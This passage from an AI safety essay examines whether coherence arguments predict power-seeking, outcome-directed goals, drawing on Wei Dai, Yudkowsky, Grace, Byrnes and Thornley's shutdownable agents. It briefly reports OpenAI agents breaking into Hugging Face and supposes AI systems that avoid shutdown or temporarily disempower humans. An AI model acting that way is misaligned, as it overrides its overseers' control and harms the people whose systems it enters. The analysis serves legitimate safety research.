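Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI safety, proposed treating two histories as the same outcome if no optimization process in our world is likely to care about the difference between them. For example, nobody is likely to care about the exact sequence of a robot's random twitches, so histories that differ only in those twitches count as the same outcome. A utility function over these outcomes can't single out the sequence the robot performed, and coherence again rules out some behavior.

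In the ten-step example, if no process cares which commands a stopped agent issues, the share of goals that favor running to the end rises from 1.7 to 50 percent. If none cares about the route either, the share is 67 percent. Wei Dai's proposal is not circular as long as someone finds out what the processes care about by examining them. But they may well care about actions. A company that trains a chatbot to be polite cares about the chatbot's exact words, which are its actions. Deciding which processes to include is also difficult, because a robot built to prefer one sequence of twitches would itself be a process that cares about twitches. Excluding such goals therefore requires predicting that nobody will build such a robot. Wei Dai was unsure what larger conclusion Yudkowsky had wanted to draw from coherence.

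In a 2026 reply to Shah's post, Yudkowsky defended the argument by saying that reinforcement learning which grades later outcomes would remove preferences for running in circles. He cited the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and argued that agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to manage it. Another commenter answered that a highly capable agent can be expected to seek power only once someone has shown that outcomes matter to it. The commenter agreed that training can make outcomes matter to an agent and that developers already train models in this way.

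This defense isn't circular, and I know of no better reason to expect goals about outcomes.

 

This argument depends on how developers train AI, not on a theorem about coherence, so it holds only where developers grade the AI on later outcomes. Developers can also reward the tone or format of each reply.

A participant in Ngo's earlier discussion of utility functions proposed a stricter rule, under which a goal must rank actions by how desirable their expected consequences are. The participant's example was a bot that tries to be innocent, which is easy to describe if its utility function can subtract points for each sin, but very hard if the function can depend only on consequences. The rule is a sensible way to pick out the agents to worry about, since agents that work backward from desired results are the ones likely to seek power. But using the rule to argue that we should expect such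 agents is circular, because it excludes all others by definition. The rule also has to prevent an agent's own actions from counting as consequences. Otherwise "I told a lie" would be a consequence, and the rule would exclude nothing.

Even people who start from expected utility disagree about what to assign utility to. Tarsney uses final outcomes, while *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, uses whole trajectories. It suggests that competition may select for agents that behave like maximizers, and says that a theory predicting an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance.

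tailcalled, in the comments on TurnTrout's post about corrigibility, suggested that restricting goals to states could serve as a definition of "smart" behavior. To do well by a goal about states, a policy has to bring those states about, and arbitrary behavior usually won't. But if "smart" means "good at bringing about states", then the claim that smart agents tend to seek power is partly true by definition, and it no longer covers everything people ordinarily call smart. Shah's musician needs great skill to play the whole song, and the goal is not about any single state.

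Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues instead that behavior alone doesn't determine whether an agent is coherent. She compares two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once they agree. Similarly, a twitching creature might have conflicting preferences, and if it can notice and correct them, its behavior will change.

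Her more realistic example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. This sequence is ideal under some utility function, but if the assistant wants its user to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to change. Grace expects an agent that makes such changes to keep roughly the same goals and pursue them with less waste. A creature that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated goal such as riding a dolphin.

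Grace's argument assumes that the agent already has preferences, though this doesn't make it circular. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, the pressure toward coherence applies only to entities whose choices can thwart their preferences. Shah accepted that an agent with weak goals might come to pursue them more strongly, but he doubted the earlier step from being intelligent to having goals at all. Ngo objected that nobody has explained what an agent's internal preferences are without referring to its behavior. He compared utility to a video game character's health points, which are useful in the game but wouldn't help someone design an artificial liver.

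Grace's argument doesn't favor goals about states either. If becoming coherent changes an agent only a little, an agent that starts with conflicting rules of conduct should end up with consistent ones. Her argument leads toward power-seeking because she expects AI systems to start out caring about things like money, points and clicks. She also leaves open how strong the pressure toward coherence is, noting that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent.

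### Choosing goals by design

The share of possible goals that have some property describes goals drawn at random, but developers can try to choose the goal space. A reader of TurnTrout's post described a robot in a hallway that should go right when a switch is set to R and left when it is set to L. If the user flips the switch and later flips it back, the robot passes the same spot again. No fixed ranking of positions explains this path, just as no ranking of cities explains the path of Ngo's traveler, yet the robot is doing what its user wants. Including the switch in the state would allow a ranking, but it could also give the robot a reason to move the switch itself.

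Byrnes wants an AI to judge its plans partly by whether humans will remain in control. This criterion depends on the path, because an AI that cared only whether humans ended up in control could disempower them now and restore their power later. He doesn't claim to know how to make an AI learn the concept reliably, or what the AI would do where the concept breaks down. The goal is still about effects on the world, so it belongs to a class in which most goals favor the AI's survival, and its safety would have to come from its particular content.

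Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. In the ten-step example, such an agent could prefer one ten-step history to another but would have no preference between running for ten steps and stopping after three. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. The agent therefore has no reason to give anything up to avoid shutdown, although it may still want resources to use while it runs. This removes the usual advantage of survival without requiring the agent to value any action for its own sake. The proof applies to agents that already have these preferences, so developers would still need a way to train agents to have them and to check that the training had worked.
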